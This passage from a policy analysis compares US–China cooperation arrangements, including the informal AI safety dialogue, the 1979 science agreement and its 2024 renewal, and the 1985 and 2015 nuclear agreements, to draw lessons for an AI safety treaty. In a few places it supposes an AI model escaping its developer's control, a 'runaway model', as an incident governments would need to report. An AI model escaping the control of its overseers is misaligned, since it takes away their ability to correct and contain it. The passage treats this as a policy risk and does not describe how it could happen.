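Compliance is a further problem. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith examined thousands of the State Department's earlier reports to Congress, obtained through a lawsuit. In a 2020 article that called the old transparency regime a failure, they described agreements that the public could not find and often weak claims of legal authority. Partly in response, the 2022 amendments require agencies to appoint an officer responsible for reporting, and direct the Government Accountability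 Office, which audits the executive for Congress, to check whether the State Department complies. Through this reporting, Congress learns what the executive has promised and can then refuse money or ask questions, but a foreign partner gains no power to enforce anything.

Britain has no equivalent statute. The 2010 Act that lets Parliament object to treaties does not cover memoranda, so ministers could make both the 2024 memorandum and the Technology Prosperity Deal without laying either before Parliament. Parliament therefore has no formal role in AI cooperation when the government chooses to make it non-binding.

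### Whether to stay informal

People who favor keeping US–China cooperation informal base their case on what the two governments are willing to do. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States leads in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Treaty negotiators would have to explain to their own governments why they were making promises to a government that was trying to hold their country back or overtake it.

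Other specialists VOA consulted also had modest expectations. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the first step was a conversation about risk, including what each country can do within its own system to reduce it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government makes its own companies' systems safer under its own rules and for its own reasons, and the two exchange technical knowledge where that helps both.

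This idea is attractive because it does not require trust. China has good reason to stop a Chinese model from escaping its developer's control, whatever the United States does. If CAISI publishes a good way to test for such behaviour, Chinese laboratories can use it without a treaty. Each side can also start at once, whereas a treaty that took three years to negotiate would probably be written around systems that developers had stopped building.

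Parallel work is less effective where one country's safety depends on what the other does. If a precaution is expensive and slows companies down, each government may want both countries to adopt it but refuse to go first for fear of falling behind. Sharing best practices does not solve that problem, though a reciprocal commitment might. The incident channel has a similar difficulty. Reporting an accident embarrasses the reporting state and mainly helps the other, so each has a reason to wait for the other to report first, which is easier when the commitment is weak.

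A treaty would help fix several defects in the present arrangements. Negotiators would have to define an incident and name the offices at each end of the channel. They could also set up a joint body with fixed meetings, which would make it clear whether a November exchange had taken place. The United States would also have a reason to pass the reporting law that Triolo thinks must come first. Much of this could go into a detailed memorandum instead, which would be far better than two press releases. But if one government then stopped reporting, the other would have no lawful countermeasure, and experience with Geneva suggests that a dialogue can end quietly when neither side is obliged to continue it.

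The common objection that neither side could detect violations applies more to limits on development than to a duty to hold meetings and answer calls. Political will is a more immediate obstacle. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A treaty between two states with no international agency would not be global governance in any ordinary sense. The administration also does not reject security agreements with China on principle. At the same summit, Trump advocated arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, according to the White House highlights in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Still, officials who speak in Kratsios's terms are unlikely to ask the Senate or Congress to approve binding rules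 for American AI companies.

The Asia Society, a New York policy and cultural organisation, has raised the more practical difficulty that neither state has an agency able to carry out such a treaty. CAISI can test models when companies agree, but it cannot compel them to hand over a model or report an accident. China's Cyberspace Administration has real power over companies, but several ministries share responsibility for AI. Chinese experts have presented the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions with no regulatory powers. An American official who called Beijing about a runaway model would need to reach someone who understood the technical report and could also give orders to a Chinese laboratory. It is not obvious who that would be, or who would fill the same role in Washington.

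Defenders of informal arrangements can fairly conclude that a treaty signed today would contain promises neither government could keep. A state without the necessary agency or statute would still be in breach, and early breaches on both sides might discredit the whole effort. But these agencies are missing partly because the arrangements are informal, since governments do not usually create an office with legal powers and a permanent budget just to exchange views. The two countries could begin with a written memorandum that names contact points, defines incidents, and sets a date by which each would create its reporting system. The treaty could enter into force once both systems existed, so neither side would owe reports it had no means of collecting.

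## The US–China science and technology agreement of 1979

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology in Washington on 31 January 1979. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, which had established diplomatic relations weeks earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement is binding, but the Senate never voted on it because it is an executive agreement. The two governments have kept renewing it, most recently in December 2024, when they narrowed it to basic research and left out AI, on which they have no binding agreement.

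### A short text with many accords beneath it

The original agreement, available as the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (1979), has eleven articles. It lists fields of cooperation, from agriculture to space, and forms of cooperation, such as joint research and student exchanges. The most demanding article, Article 7, requires each government to use its "best efforts" to let the other's researchers and equipment in and out, and to give them access to places, institutions and data. But all activities depend on available funds (Article 5) and on each country's laws and regulations (Article 6), so a government that ran no joint projects for a year would probably not be in breach.

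Agencies carry out the work under narrower accords with each other. The Congressional Research Service estimates there are about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in fields that include health, nuclear safety, and standards and measurement. Lawyers call this design a framework with annexes. A stable main agreement sets the goals and powers, and the technical documents beneath it are easier to change. Under one accord, American and Chinese weather agencies measured greenhouse gases together at Mount Waliguan in western China for more than 20 years, according to the USC US-China Institute. Article 11 allows the accords to continue if the main agreement ends.

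A Joint Commission with a co-chair from each country plans and monitors the work, and can set up working groups. Under Article 10, it should ordinarily meet once a year, but the Congressional Research Service reports that full meetings typically take place every two years, with a smaller secretariat meeting in between. Each government names an "executive agent" to coordinate its side. China's is now the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the American one is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

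In 2011 Congress barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NASA from spending money on bilateral activities with China. OSTP held talks with Chinese officials anyway, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy, and the Government Accountability Office concluded that OSTP had broken the law. China had little ground for complaint, since the agreement makes all activities under it depend on available funds. An AI agreement that named one agency to run it would face the same risk of a spending ban, unless the legislature had approved both the agreement and the agency's role.

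The agreement runs for five years at a time and is renewed only if both governments agree, so a dissatisfied government can withhold renewal until it gets changes. The United States seems to have used this leverage in 2018. Official texts from the U.S. Department of State, *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), show that the two governments signed short extensions in January and June before agreeing on new intellectual property rules in September.

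### The renewal crisis of 2023–2024

The agreement was next due to expire on 27 August 2023. In June, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*, a group of House Republicans including Elise Stefanik wrote to the secretary of state to oppose renewal. Their letter, sent four months after the surveillance balloon incident, cited a project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched instrument-carrying balloons.

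Critics could also point to a 2017 finding by US patent officials, reported by the Congressional Research Service, that China had commercialised more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement without any commercial benefit to the United States. American firms complained that a joint clean energy centre, set up in 2009 and praised by officials on both sides, had helped China get ahead in fields such as electric vehicles. Supporters replied that the agreement gave American scientists access to large pools of research subjects and long-running health studies. In *Bridging the Divide*, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, argued for renewing the agreement with stronger protections for data and for researchers' personal security.

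The Biden administration sought short extensions to allow more time for negotiations. The two governments signed a six-month extension in Beijing on 31 August 2023, four days after the expiry date, and later a second one. Negotiators had still not finished when the second extension ended on 27 August 2024, and the agreement lapsed.

Opposition in the House hardened during the gap. In September the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a report that federally funded research had helped China advance in hypersonic weapons, nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that "under no circumstances should the administration renew this deal", according to The Washington Times (2024). The House also passed the *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024*, which would have required the State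 Department to notify Congress before entering into, renewing or extending the agreement. The bill would not have given Congress a vote on the agreement, and it had not become law when the administration signed the renewal.

Officials signed the amended agreement in Beijing on 13 December 2024 through an exchange of notes. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) reported that they backdated it to the day of the lapse, so there was formally no gap. The current term therefore runs until August 2029, and the next American president will decide whether to extend the agreement again.

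### What the 2024 amendments changed

The new clauses on researcher safety respond to American fears that China might detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes two of them. One, on prompt entry and exit, repeats Article 7 of the 1979 text almost word for word. The other, which was not in the 1979 text, says that neither party "should" arbitrarily detain or threaten anyone, or impose an exit ban, in connection with joint work. Treaty drafters normally write "shall" for a duty and "should" for an expectation, so China could argue that it has accepted no firm obligation on the point the United States cared about most.

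An annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity. CSIS describes it as a mechanism that agencies can choose to use for exchanging government data. It may help agencies that already want to share, but it would do little to persuade reluctant ones.

The State Department said the amendments also strengthened the provisions on dispute resolution, according to the South China Morning Post. A US official told reporters that the agreement now has an exit clause for non-compliance, according to GPS Daily's *Washington, Beijing renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement*. The 1979 text had neither, so a party that wanted to leave early because of a breach had to rely on the slow procedure in the general law of treaties. An express exit clause is easier to use and gives the agreement more force between the two states, though the only sanction is still to stop cooperating.

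The largest change narrows the agreement's scope. Article 4 of the original committed both governments to encourage contacts between universities as well as agencies. The amended agreement covers only cooperation between the governments in basic research. CSIS notes that Washington had always regarded the agreement as governing only the US government's own work, while Beijing saw it as support for scientific cooperation in general. The change may therefore matter more in China, where universities answer to the state and a professor may find it useful to show that the agreement covers a project.

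### Whether any AI work could take place under it

When the agreement was renewed, the State Department said that it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The US government considers these technologies important to national security, and the Associated Press reported in *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* that they include AI and quantum computing. Chinese state media understood the exclusion in the same way. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) lists AI and semiconductors among the excluded subjects, and climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality among those that remain.

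In practice, the only binding science agreement between the two leading AI powers does not allow work on AI safety. The argument that safety work is still allowed, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour does not develop it, is weak. The White House's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes techniques for assessing AI and technologies that improve its safety. American and Chinese agencies already have accords on standards and measurement, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But American agencies have to clear each project with the rest of the government, which would be unlikely to approve one that involved examining advanced models with Chinese officials.

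### Open data and Chinese law

American agencies generally expect scientists to share the data behind publicly funded research, while Chinese law increasingly treats data as something the state must protect. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, which covers information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. A separate 2021 law on personal information restricts the export of data about individuals. That law can also apply outside China when a foreign organisation analyses the activities of people in China, according to a handout from HCCA, an American association of health-care compliance officers.

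Regulators relaxed these rules in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can now leave China without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. This helps geologists more than medical researchers, because medical records count as sensitive personal information. Exporting the records of 10,000 or more people in a year still generally requires the assessment.

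The law on state secrets is a harder problem because researchers may not know what it covers. It extends to science and technology, and a 2024 revision added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells that he said he had believed was ordinary commercial information. His work was unrelated to the 1979 agreement, but such cases show Chinese scientists that when they are unsure about a dataset, it is safest not to send it.

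The rule that domestic law cannot excuse a breach is little help under the 1979 agreement, because Article 6 made cooperation subject to each country's laws. When China tightened its data laws, it therefore reduced its own duty to provide access. The 2024 version adds that cooperation must also be consistent with each party's international obligations. American officials could cite this provision if a new Chinese rule blocked a project, but it probably wouldn't be decisive.

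The same conflict arose earlier over inventions. Mark Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, describes it in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). Under the agreement, the two sides were to share rights in joint inventions, but a Chinese regulation on technology imports gave ownership of improvements to whoever made them, which in practice favoured the Chinese partner. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had negotiated the agreement, could not fix this because the regulation came from the State Council and outranked the ministry's agreement. China amended the regulation in 2019, after the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization. The Chinese version of the 2024 text translates "regulations" with a word for lower-ranking rules, and Cohen fears that minor officials could use this to bring the old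 restrictions back.

China has sometimes obstructed cooperation without a clear legal basis. The Congressional Research Service reports that China has withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, the institute refused to cooperate with its American partner after the pandemic, so investigators could not retrieve records of US-funded research. There is no public sign that the US government used the agreement to demand the records, and a "best efforts" clause subject to Chinese law would have been a poor basis for such a demand.

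The United States no longer consistently supports openness either. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut off researchers in China from its restricted databases of human health and genetic information. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect both governments to resist sharing data. An incident report describing how a model escaped its controls could count as important data in China and as sensitive technology in the United States.

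### 2025 and 2026

The State Department published the amended text in April 2025. According to Cohen, press reports that month suggested that the department planned to close the office responsible for such agreements. Soon afterwards, CSIS judged that cooperation between the two governments was still "highly constrained". The Chinese state news agency ECNS described "a narrower but continuing framework" in *Shifting tech landscape* (May 2026), but its recent examples were mostly seminars, student visits and unofficial dialogues. It mentioned no meeting of the Joint Commission, and neither government seems to have announced one since the renewal.

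American restrictions have spread beyond sensitive technology. In May 2025 the NIH stopped universities from passing grant money to foreign partners through its established scheme, and The Economist found that grants with a foreign component were 38 per cent lower in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before. That figure covers all countries, not only China. In July 2026 the Pentagon named 130 foreign institutions that it accuses of problematic activities, 88 of them Chinese, including Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of politicising and "weaponizing" research, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The National Science Foundation also moved in July to ban the scientists it funds from working with many Chinese institutions.

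A broader ban may follow. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule barring the use of federal awards to support any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with countries such as foreign adversaries (Inside Government Contracts, *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework*, 2026). Only a statute or the head of an agency could grant exceptions, according to the American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule*. Congress has barred the budget office from finalising the rule before 11 December 2026 (The Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026).

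The rule would apply to grants and similar awards, not to all agency spending, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Government scientists could perhaps keep working with Chinese counterparts under the agreement, while university researchers on federal grants could not. Even if the rule stopped most joint work, the United States would probably not be in breach, because the agreement depends on available funds.

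### Why it survived

One explanation is that the binding form kept a channel open. The agreement outlasted the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, as the American Society for Cell Biology notes in *Political Pressure Puts Longstanding Science Agreement in Jeopardy*, and later the trade war and the pandemic. The contrast with the Geneva talks on AI, which simply lapsed, may also support this explanation. When the science agreement was about to expire, officials had to choose between replacing it and letting it go, and they replaced it after a gap.

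But the expiry date forced that choice, and a non-binding memorandum can have an expiry date too. The comparison is also unfair to the AI talks, since influenza and air quality are much easier subjects. The agreement also did not maintain the level of cooperation. CSIS reports that joint publications have declined since 2018 and that exchanges fell sharply during the pandemic, although the agreement was in force throughout.

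The other explanation is that the agreement survived because negotiators removed what the two sides were fighting about. *From Collaboration to Controversy*, a history from the University of California San Diego, supports a milder version of this. It argues that science came first in 1979 because it was politically safe, and that a narrower scope might help the agreement serve that purpose again. The evidence for this explanation is stronger, but it is only partly right. Negotiators took out contested research, but they also added contested rules on intellectual property, exit bans and data, all of which Washington wanted. The legal form probably helped Washington get these rules, because a renewal gave American officials a text to amend and a moment when China needed their signature.

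Narrowing the scope worked because much useful science remained after AI and semiconductors were excluded. An AI safety agreement could exclude military systems or the details of how companies train their models, but it could not exclude advanced AI altogether, because that is its subject.

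## The US–China civil nuclear agreement of 1985

Cooperation on civil nuclear power was harder for the United States and China than cooperation on basic research, because the reactors they wanted to trade produce spent fuel containing plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. The two governments signed a binding agreement on nuclear trade in July 1985, and it entered into force that December. American companies could not export reactors or fuel under it until March 1998, because Congress had approved it on conditions that took twelve years to meet. A successor agreement signed in 2015 runs until 2045, although the US government now refuses much of the trade it permits.

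### What section 123 requires

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies may export reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel only to a partner that has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, class these as "congressional-executive agreements", meaning executive agreements that rest on a statute. The agreements allow trade but do not guarantee it. Each export of fuel or equipment still needs a licence, normally from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and companies need authorisation from the Department of Energy to transfer know-how, such as a reactor design.

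Congress made the rules much stricter in 1978, four years after India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An agreement with a country that has no recognised nuclear weapons must now contain nine guarantees:

- Safeguards on everything transferred last indefinitely. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.
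- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all the partner's peaceful nuclear activities, including those with no American supplies.
- The partner uses nothing it receives for explosives or any military purpose.
- The United States can demand its supplies back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
- The partner passes nothing on without American consent.
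- It keeps the material physically secure.
- It gets approval before enriching the material or reprocessing it, which means separating the plutonium from spent fuel.
- It gets approval for the places where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The same conditions cover anything it builds with sensitive American technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers, so the requirement for IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities did not apply to it. The main legal dispute in 1985 was over whether the other conditions applied, and how strictly.

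The president sends the text to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it will help spread nuclear weapons. Congress then has 30 days for consultation and 60 days for review, not counting long adjournments. If the agreement meets all the conditions, it can enter into force unless Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents need two thirds of both houses to block the agreement. If the president exempts the agreement from any condition, it can enter into force only if Congress enacts a resolution of approval. Presidents therefore have a strong reason to negotiate agreements that meet the conditions, or at least to claim that the agreements meet them.

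### The loose wording of 1985

Negotiations began in 1981, and officials initialled a draft in April 1984 during President Ronald Reagan's visit to Beijing. Soon afterwards, American intelligence reported that Chinese scientists were at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that was enriching uranium outside IAEA safeguards. Weeks writes in *Sino-U.S. Nuclear Cooperation at a Crossroads*, an article written before trade began, that the administration then asked Beijing for new guarantees, which Chinese officials rejected as insulting.

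In June 1985 Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, showed Chinese officials a written summary of what US law prohibited. They endorsed it orally but did not sign it, and the US administration accepted the oral endorsement. Energy Secretary John Herrington and Vice Premier Li Peng signed the agreement on 23 July. It was the first American nuclear trade agreement with a communist state.

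Article 8 was one of three provisions in the *Agreement Between the United States and China for Cooperation* that troubled Congress. It replaced safeguards with a promise to arrange "exchanges of information and visits" through diplomatic channels. The United States had asked for IAEA safeguards, but China refused, arguing that as a nuclear power it should be treated as the equal of the United States. Critics replied that China had accepted such safeguards in its agreements with Argentina, Brazil and Japan, and that American exports to Britain and France were subject to European safeguards even though both had nuclear weapons.

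Article 2 contained another unusual sentence, which restated the general rule that internal law cannot excuse a breach. China reportedly asked for it after seeing other countries quarrel with Washington when Congress changed the export rules in 1978. Thomas Roberts, the NRC's acting chairman, warned the president that the sentence could reduce American flexibility. The State Department answered that the rule already bound the United States, and that exports were "a matter of implementation, not a matter of obligation". The same article made cooperation subject to each side's laws and licence requirements, so a refusal to export would not breach the agreement.

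#### Who could say no to reprocessing

The third provision, Article 5(2), dealt with reprocessing. Other American agreements plainly forbid it without US approval. Chinese negotiators had resisted such a rule as an infringement of sovereignty, and the two sides settled on a procedure instead:

1. Each government declares that it has no plans to reprocess material covered by the agreement.
2. If one of them later wants to, they consult, and both must consider the request "favorably".
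3. They seek a long-term arrangement within six months, and neither acts during that time.
4. If they fail, they consult on measures "in order to undertake such activities on an interim basis".

Critics in Congress thought the last step assumed that reprocessing would go ahead, so the United States could delay China but hardly refuse. The Reagan administration relied on a later sentence, in which both sides agree to refrain from anything that "either party believes" would prejudge the long-term arrangements or harm cooperation. The administration took this to mean that the United States only had to state such a belief and China would have to wait. The text never mentioned American approval and required both sides not to hamper each other's nuclear programmes, so China could present the procedure as consultation between equals.

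The administration's reading was defensible, but it made an American veto depend on one clause near the end of a very long paragraph. Roberts told Reagan that the NRC would have preferred a clear statement of US consent rights. Nobody tested the wording, because the two governments made no arrangements for reprocessing under the 1985 agreement.

### Congress adds its conditions

The administration submitted the agreement as meeting every requirement of section 123. Representative Edward Markey, its leading opponent, argued that it did not and wanted the president to resubmit it with exemptions, which would have required Congress to vote to approve it. Senator John Glenn proposed verification modelled on IAEA safeguards. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, broadly shared Glenn's reservations but found nothing that ruled out approval. It could not examine the reports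 of Chinese weapons assistance because the CIA would not give it the intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

Congress chose a middle course. In a joint resolution, *Public Law 99-183* (1985), it declared that it favoured the agreement but barred any export licence under it, "notwithstanding any other provision of law or any international agreement", until the president had certified three things:

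- The visits and exchanges of information were designed to be effective in ensuring peaceful use.
- China had provided more information about its non-proliferation policies and was not helping other countries to acquire nuclear weapons in violation of US law.
- The duty to consider reprocessing requests favourably would not prejudice an American decision to refuse them.

The president also had to report on China's record, and Congress then had another 30 days of session to react. The House passed the resolution by 307 to 112, and Reagan signed it on 16 December. The agreement entered into force two weeks later, but no trade was possible under it.

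Representative Howard Wolpe objected that Congress was trying to fix a bilateral agreement by adding its own interpretations. He was legally right, since an American statute could not change what China had agreed to. But Congress could withhold licences without China's consent, and China had no claim for breach because the agreement had never obliged the United States to export anything. So the sentence on internal law did not give Beijing the protection against Congress that it had wanted.

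Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush signed the certifications. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by statute and added a demand for "clear and unequivocal assurances" that China was not helping anyone acquire nuclear weapons. The president also had to report either that China had made political progress or that lifting the suspension was in the US national interest.

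The deadlock ended in 1997, when both governments wanted a success for President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington. American companies were lobbying for access to a market they valued at up to $50 billion. Shortly before the visit, China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of states that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, and promised in a confidential letter not to begin new nuclear projects in Iran. President Bill Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and the review period ended on 18 March without Congress passing legislation to stop him.

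#### Did the conditions work?

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) traces a change in Chinese policy. China rejected non-proliferation rules in the 1960s and 1970s, but it joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and in 1996 it pledged not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 recorded no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran.

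It is difficult to say how much of this Congress caused. China had its own reasons for wanting to be accepted as a responsible power, and American companies still could not export reactors to it for six years after it joined the treaty. The best evidence that the conditions influenced China is that it took the 1997 steps just when they could secure the certification. The best evidence against this is that China kept building reactors in Pakistan after 2004, when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a larger body that sets export guidelines. The US government considered the later reactors inconsistent with China's commitments to that group.

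The delay also put American companies at a disadvantage. While they waited, China started up its first large commercial nuclear plant, at Daya Bay, with French reactors. Washington could hold out because the NRC would not license exports without the president's certification, but it could not stop other countries from selling. Such conditions seem likely to work best when the partner badly wants something that only one country can provide.

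### What American officials could check

The visits had rules of their own, in a memorandum that the two governments initialled in June 1987 and left unsigned until May 1998. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Concerning Reciprocal Arrangements for Exchanges of Information and Visits* (1998) contains the text. Verification worked as follows:

1. When a shipment arrived, the receiving government confirmed it within 30 days through diplomatic channels.
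2. At either side's request, the two exchanged information on the quantity, physical form and isotopic composition of the material, and on where it was. For a reactor, this included the fuel loaded and the heat generated, which help experts estimate how much plutonium the spent fuel should contain.
3. Officials chosen by the supplying government visited each reactor and its spent-fuel pool once a year, if possible during refuelling. They could visit other items at least every two years.
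4. The two governments took up any discrepancy through diplomatic channels, and could agree on extra visits in "special circumstances".

The arrangement was much weaker than IAEA safeguards. Visitors could "observe and exchange views", but the memorandum gave them no express right to take measurements or install cameras, and extra visits required China's agreement. The Department of Energy acknowledged that visits would be rarer than IAEA inspections. It argued that China had little reason to misuse American fuel because it already had military plants for making weapons material, and that China would lose all further supplies if it did misuse the fuel.

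That was a reasonable argument about fuel in the 1990s, when the main danger was what China might help other countries do. It was also an argument for trusting China's incentives rather than relying on the visits. The memorandum made the information confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system worked. A comparable agreement between Australia and China offers some indirect reassurance. Australia's safeguards office reported that all Australian nuclear material in China in 2013 was accounted for and none had gone to non-peaceful uses.

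Know-how proved harder to control than fuel. After 1998, Washington wanted a general assurance that China would not pass American reactor technology to third countries, while Beijing offered assurances case by case. The Energy Department held up 16 technology export applications because of this disagreement, according to a leaked NRC memorandum from 2000. An exchange of diplomatic notes in 2003 established a procedure. An AI agreement would face a worse version of this problem, because research methods and copied models leave inspectors nothing to count the way they can count fuel rods.

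### The 2015 agreement

The 1985 agreement was due to expire on 30 December 2015. President Barack Obama sent its replacement to Congress in April, and this time the review met little opposition. Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution expressing disfavour, but the Senate took no action on it. The new agreement entered into force on 29 October 2015 for 30 years, and either side can leave with one year's notice.

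Article 6 of the Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (2015) corrects the clause on reprocessing. Neither side may reprocess material covered by the agreement "unless the Parties agree", which is the plain rule the NRC had asked for thirty years earlier. The two governments also grant each other that consent in advance, giving China permission in principle. The consent takes effect only once they have settled the procedures, and China must use facilities that are under IAEA safeguards or, in some cases, eligible for them. Article 2 no longer contains the sentence on internal law.

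The agreement also made management clearer by naming the offices responsible on each side: the State Department, the Energy Department and the NRC for the United States, and the National Energy Administration and the Atomic Energy Authority for China. An annex, the Agreed Minute, provides for lists of approved technologies and recipients that the two sides update every year. It also sets out steps to take if either government doubts that safeguards are being applied properly, such as reviewing a plant's design and exchanging its records. The agreement still has no standing joint commission like the one under the science agreement.

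Some critics feared that China could take plutonium from American-designed reactors for weapons. In 2015, the Congressional Research Service considered this unlikely because no country had used reactors of this type to make plutonium for its weapons, China already had enough weapons material, and the Pentagon expected it to keep a limited nuclear force. The last reason is now much weaker. Outside experts put China's stockpile at about 250 warheads in 2015, and by 2024 the Pentagon's estimate was above 600. China also stopped publishing figures on its civil plutonium after its declaration for 2016. These changes weaken the earlier assumption that China had no motive to misuse American material, though they do not prove that it has done so.

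#### Export restrictions since 2018

The trade was large for a time. Westinghouse sold China four reactors in 2007, in a deal announced at $8 billion, and agreed to transfer the design so that Chinese companies could build more. All four were running by 2019.

In October 2018 the Energy Department announced that it would generally refuse new technology transfers to China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, and new transfers involving small modular reactors and other advanced designs. It cited China's efforts to obtain nuclear technology outside the agreed channels and the risk of military use. American prosecutors had charged the company in 2016 with conspiring to obtain nuclear assistance without authorisation, and an engineer who had recruited American experts for it went to prison. In 2019 the Commerce Department added the company to its export blacklist. The government tightened licensing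 again in 2023, and in 2025, during the tariff dispute, it reportedly suspended some licences for nuclear plant equipment.

None of these measures required the United States to leave the agreement. Under Article 3, neither government has to transfer technology when its own laws do not allow it, and every export needs a licence anyway. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin still listed the agreement as running until October 2045. It has no renewal clause, so a third agreement would have to go through Congress. A separate 1998 arrangement on nuclear technologies between the two countries' agencies has expired, according to the Department of Energy.

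The agreement has therefore lasted much better than the trade. It still has some practical value because its verification rules and restrictions on use apply to reactors and fuel already in China. Under the 1985 text, the equivalent articles would have remained in force even if the agreement ended. An AI agreement could likewise keep its protections in force for anything a government cannot take back, such as test results or details of a model's weaknesses.

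### India: approved in Washington, blocked in Delhi

India was a more difficult partner under section 123 because it had nuclear weapons but had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress passed a special law in 2006 exempting cooperation with India from some of the usual requirements, and a second in October 2008 approving the agreement. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008 for 40 years. The United States consented to India reprocessing American-supplied material, on condition that India built a new plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement in 2010 set out the procedures, including American inspections of physical security at the new facilities.

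India's Parliament then passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act in August 2010. In most countries with nuclear power, the company that operates a plant pays for an accident, whoever caused it, and suppliers are largely protected from liability. Under section 17(b) of the Indian law, an operator that had paid compensation could recover money from a supplier whose equipment was defective. Section 46 also left open the possibility of claims under other laws.

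Indian legislators had a strong reason for this. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, had killed thousands of people. Weeks before the vote, an Indian court had sentenced seven of the plant's former managers to two years in prison. Few politicians wanted to be seen shielding another foreign supplier.

Westinghouse and General Electric would not sell reactors on those terms. In 2015 the two governments tried to work around the problem without changing the law. India set up an insurance pool and issued an official explanation that the Act allowed operators to claim against suppliers but did not require contracts to provide for such claims. That explanation does not bind a court, and it did not convince the companies. Westinghouse and India's state nuclear company agreed in principle on six reactors in Andhra Pradesh but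 signed no construction contract.

There were other obstacles besides the law. Westinghouse's reactors were expensive, and the company went bankrupt in 2017. Russia's state nuclear company kept building at Kudankulam in southern India, which suggests that a state-backed supplier could accept a risk that private firms would not. More than a decade after Congress approved the agreement, it had not produced any American power reactors in India.

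In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 Act with a new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their written contract says so, or from an individual who caused the damage intentionally. This change removes the American suppliers' main legal objection, though they still have to agree on price and financing, and a later Parliament could restore the old rule. The law also opens nuclear power to private Indian companies.

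### Designing around domestic law

Congress could add conditions to the China agreement without breaching it because the agreement permitted nuclear trade without requiring it. But if Congress approved an AI safety agreement that required governments to report incidents, then barred officials from sending reports until the president had certified China's good behaviour, the United States would be in breach as soon as a report fell due. American negotiators should therefore settle such conditions before ratification, or write into the agreement that the duties begin only after certification.

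A standing statute like section 123 would help with AI agreements. Congress could list in advance what any agreement must contain, such as limits on sharing test results with third parties and a right to stop cooperation after a concealed incident, and set a fixed period for review. Foreign governments would then know Washington's requirements before negotiations began. But AI models change, unlike the properties of plutonium, so the list could soon be out of date. Congress would probably do better to put the main principles in the statute and let an agency update the technical conditions.

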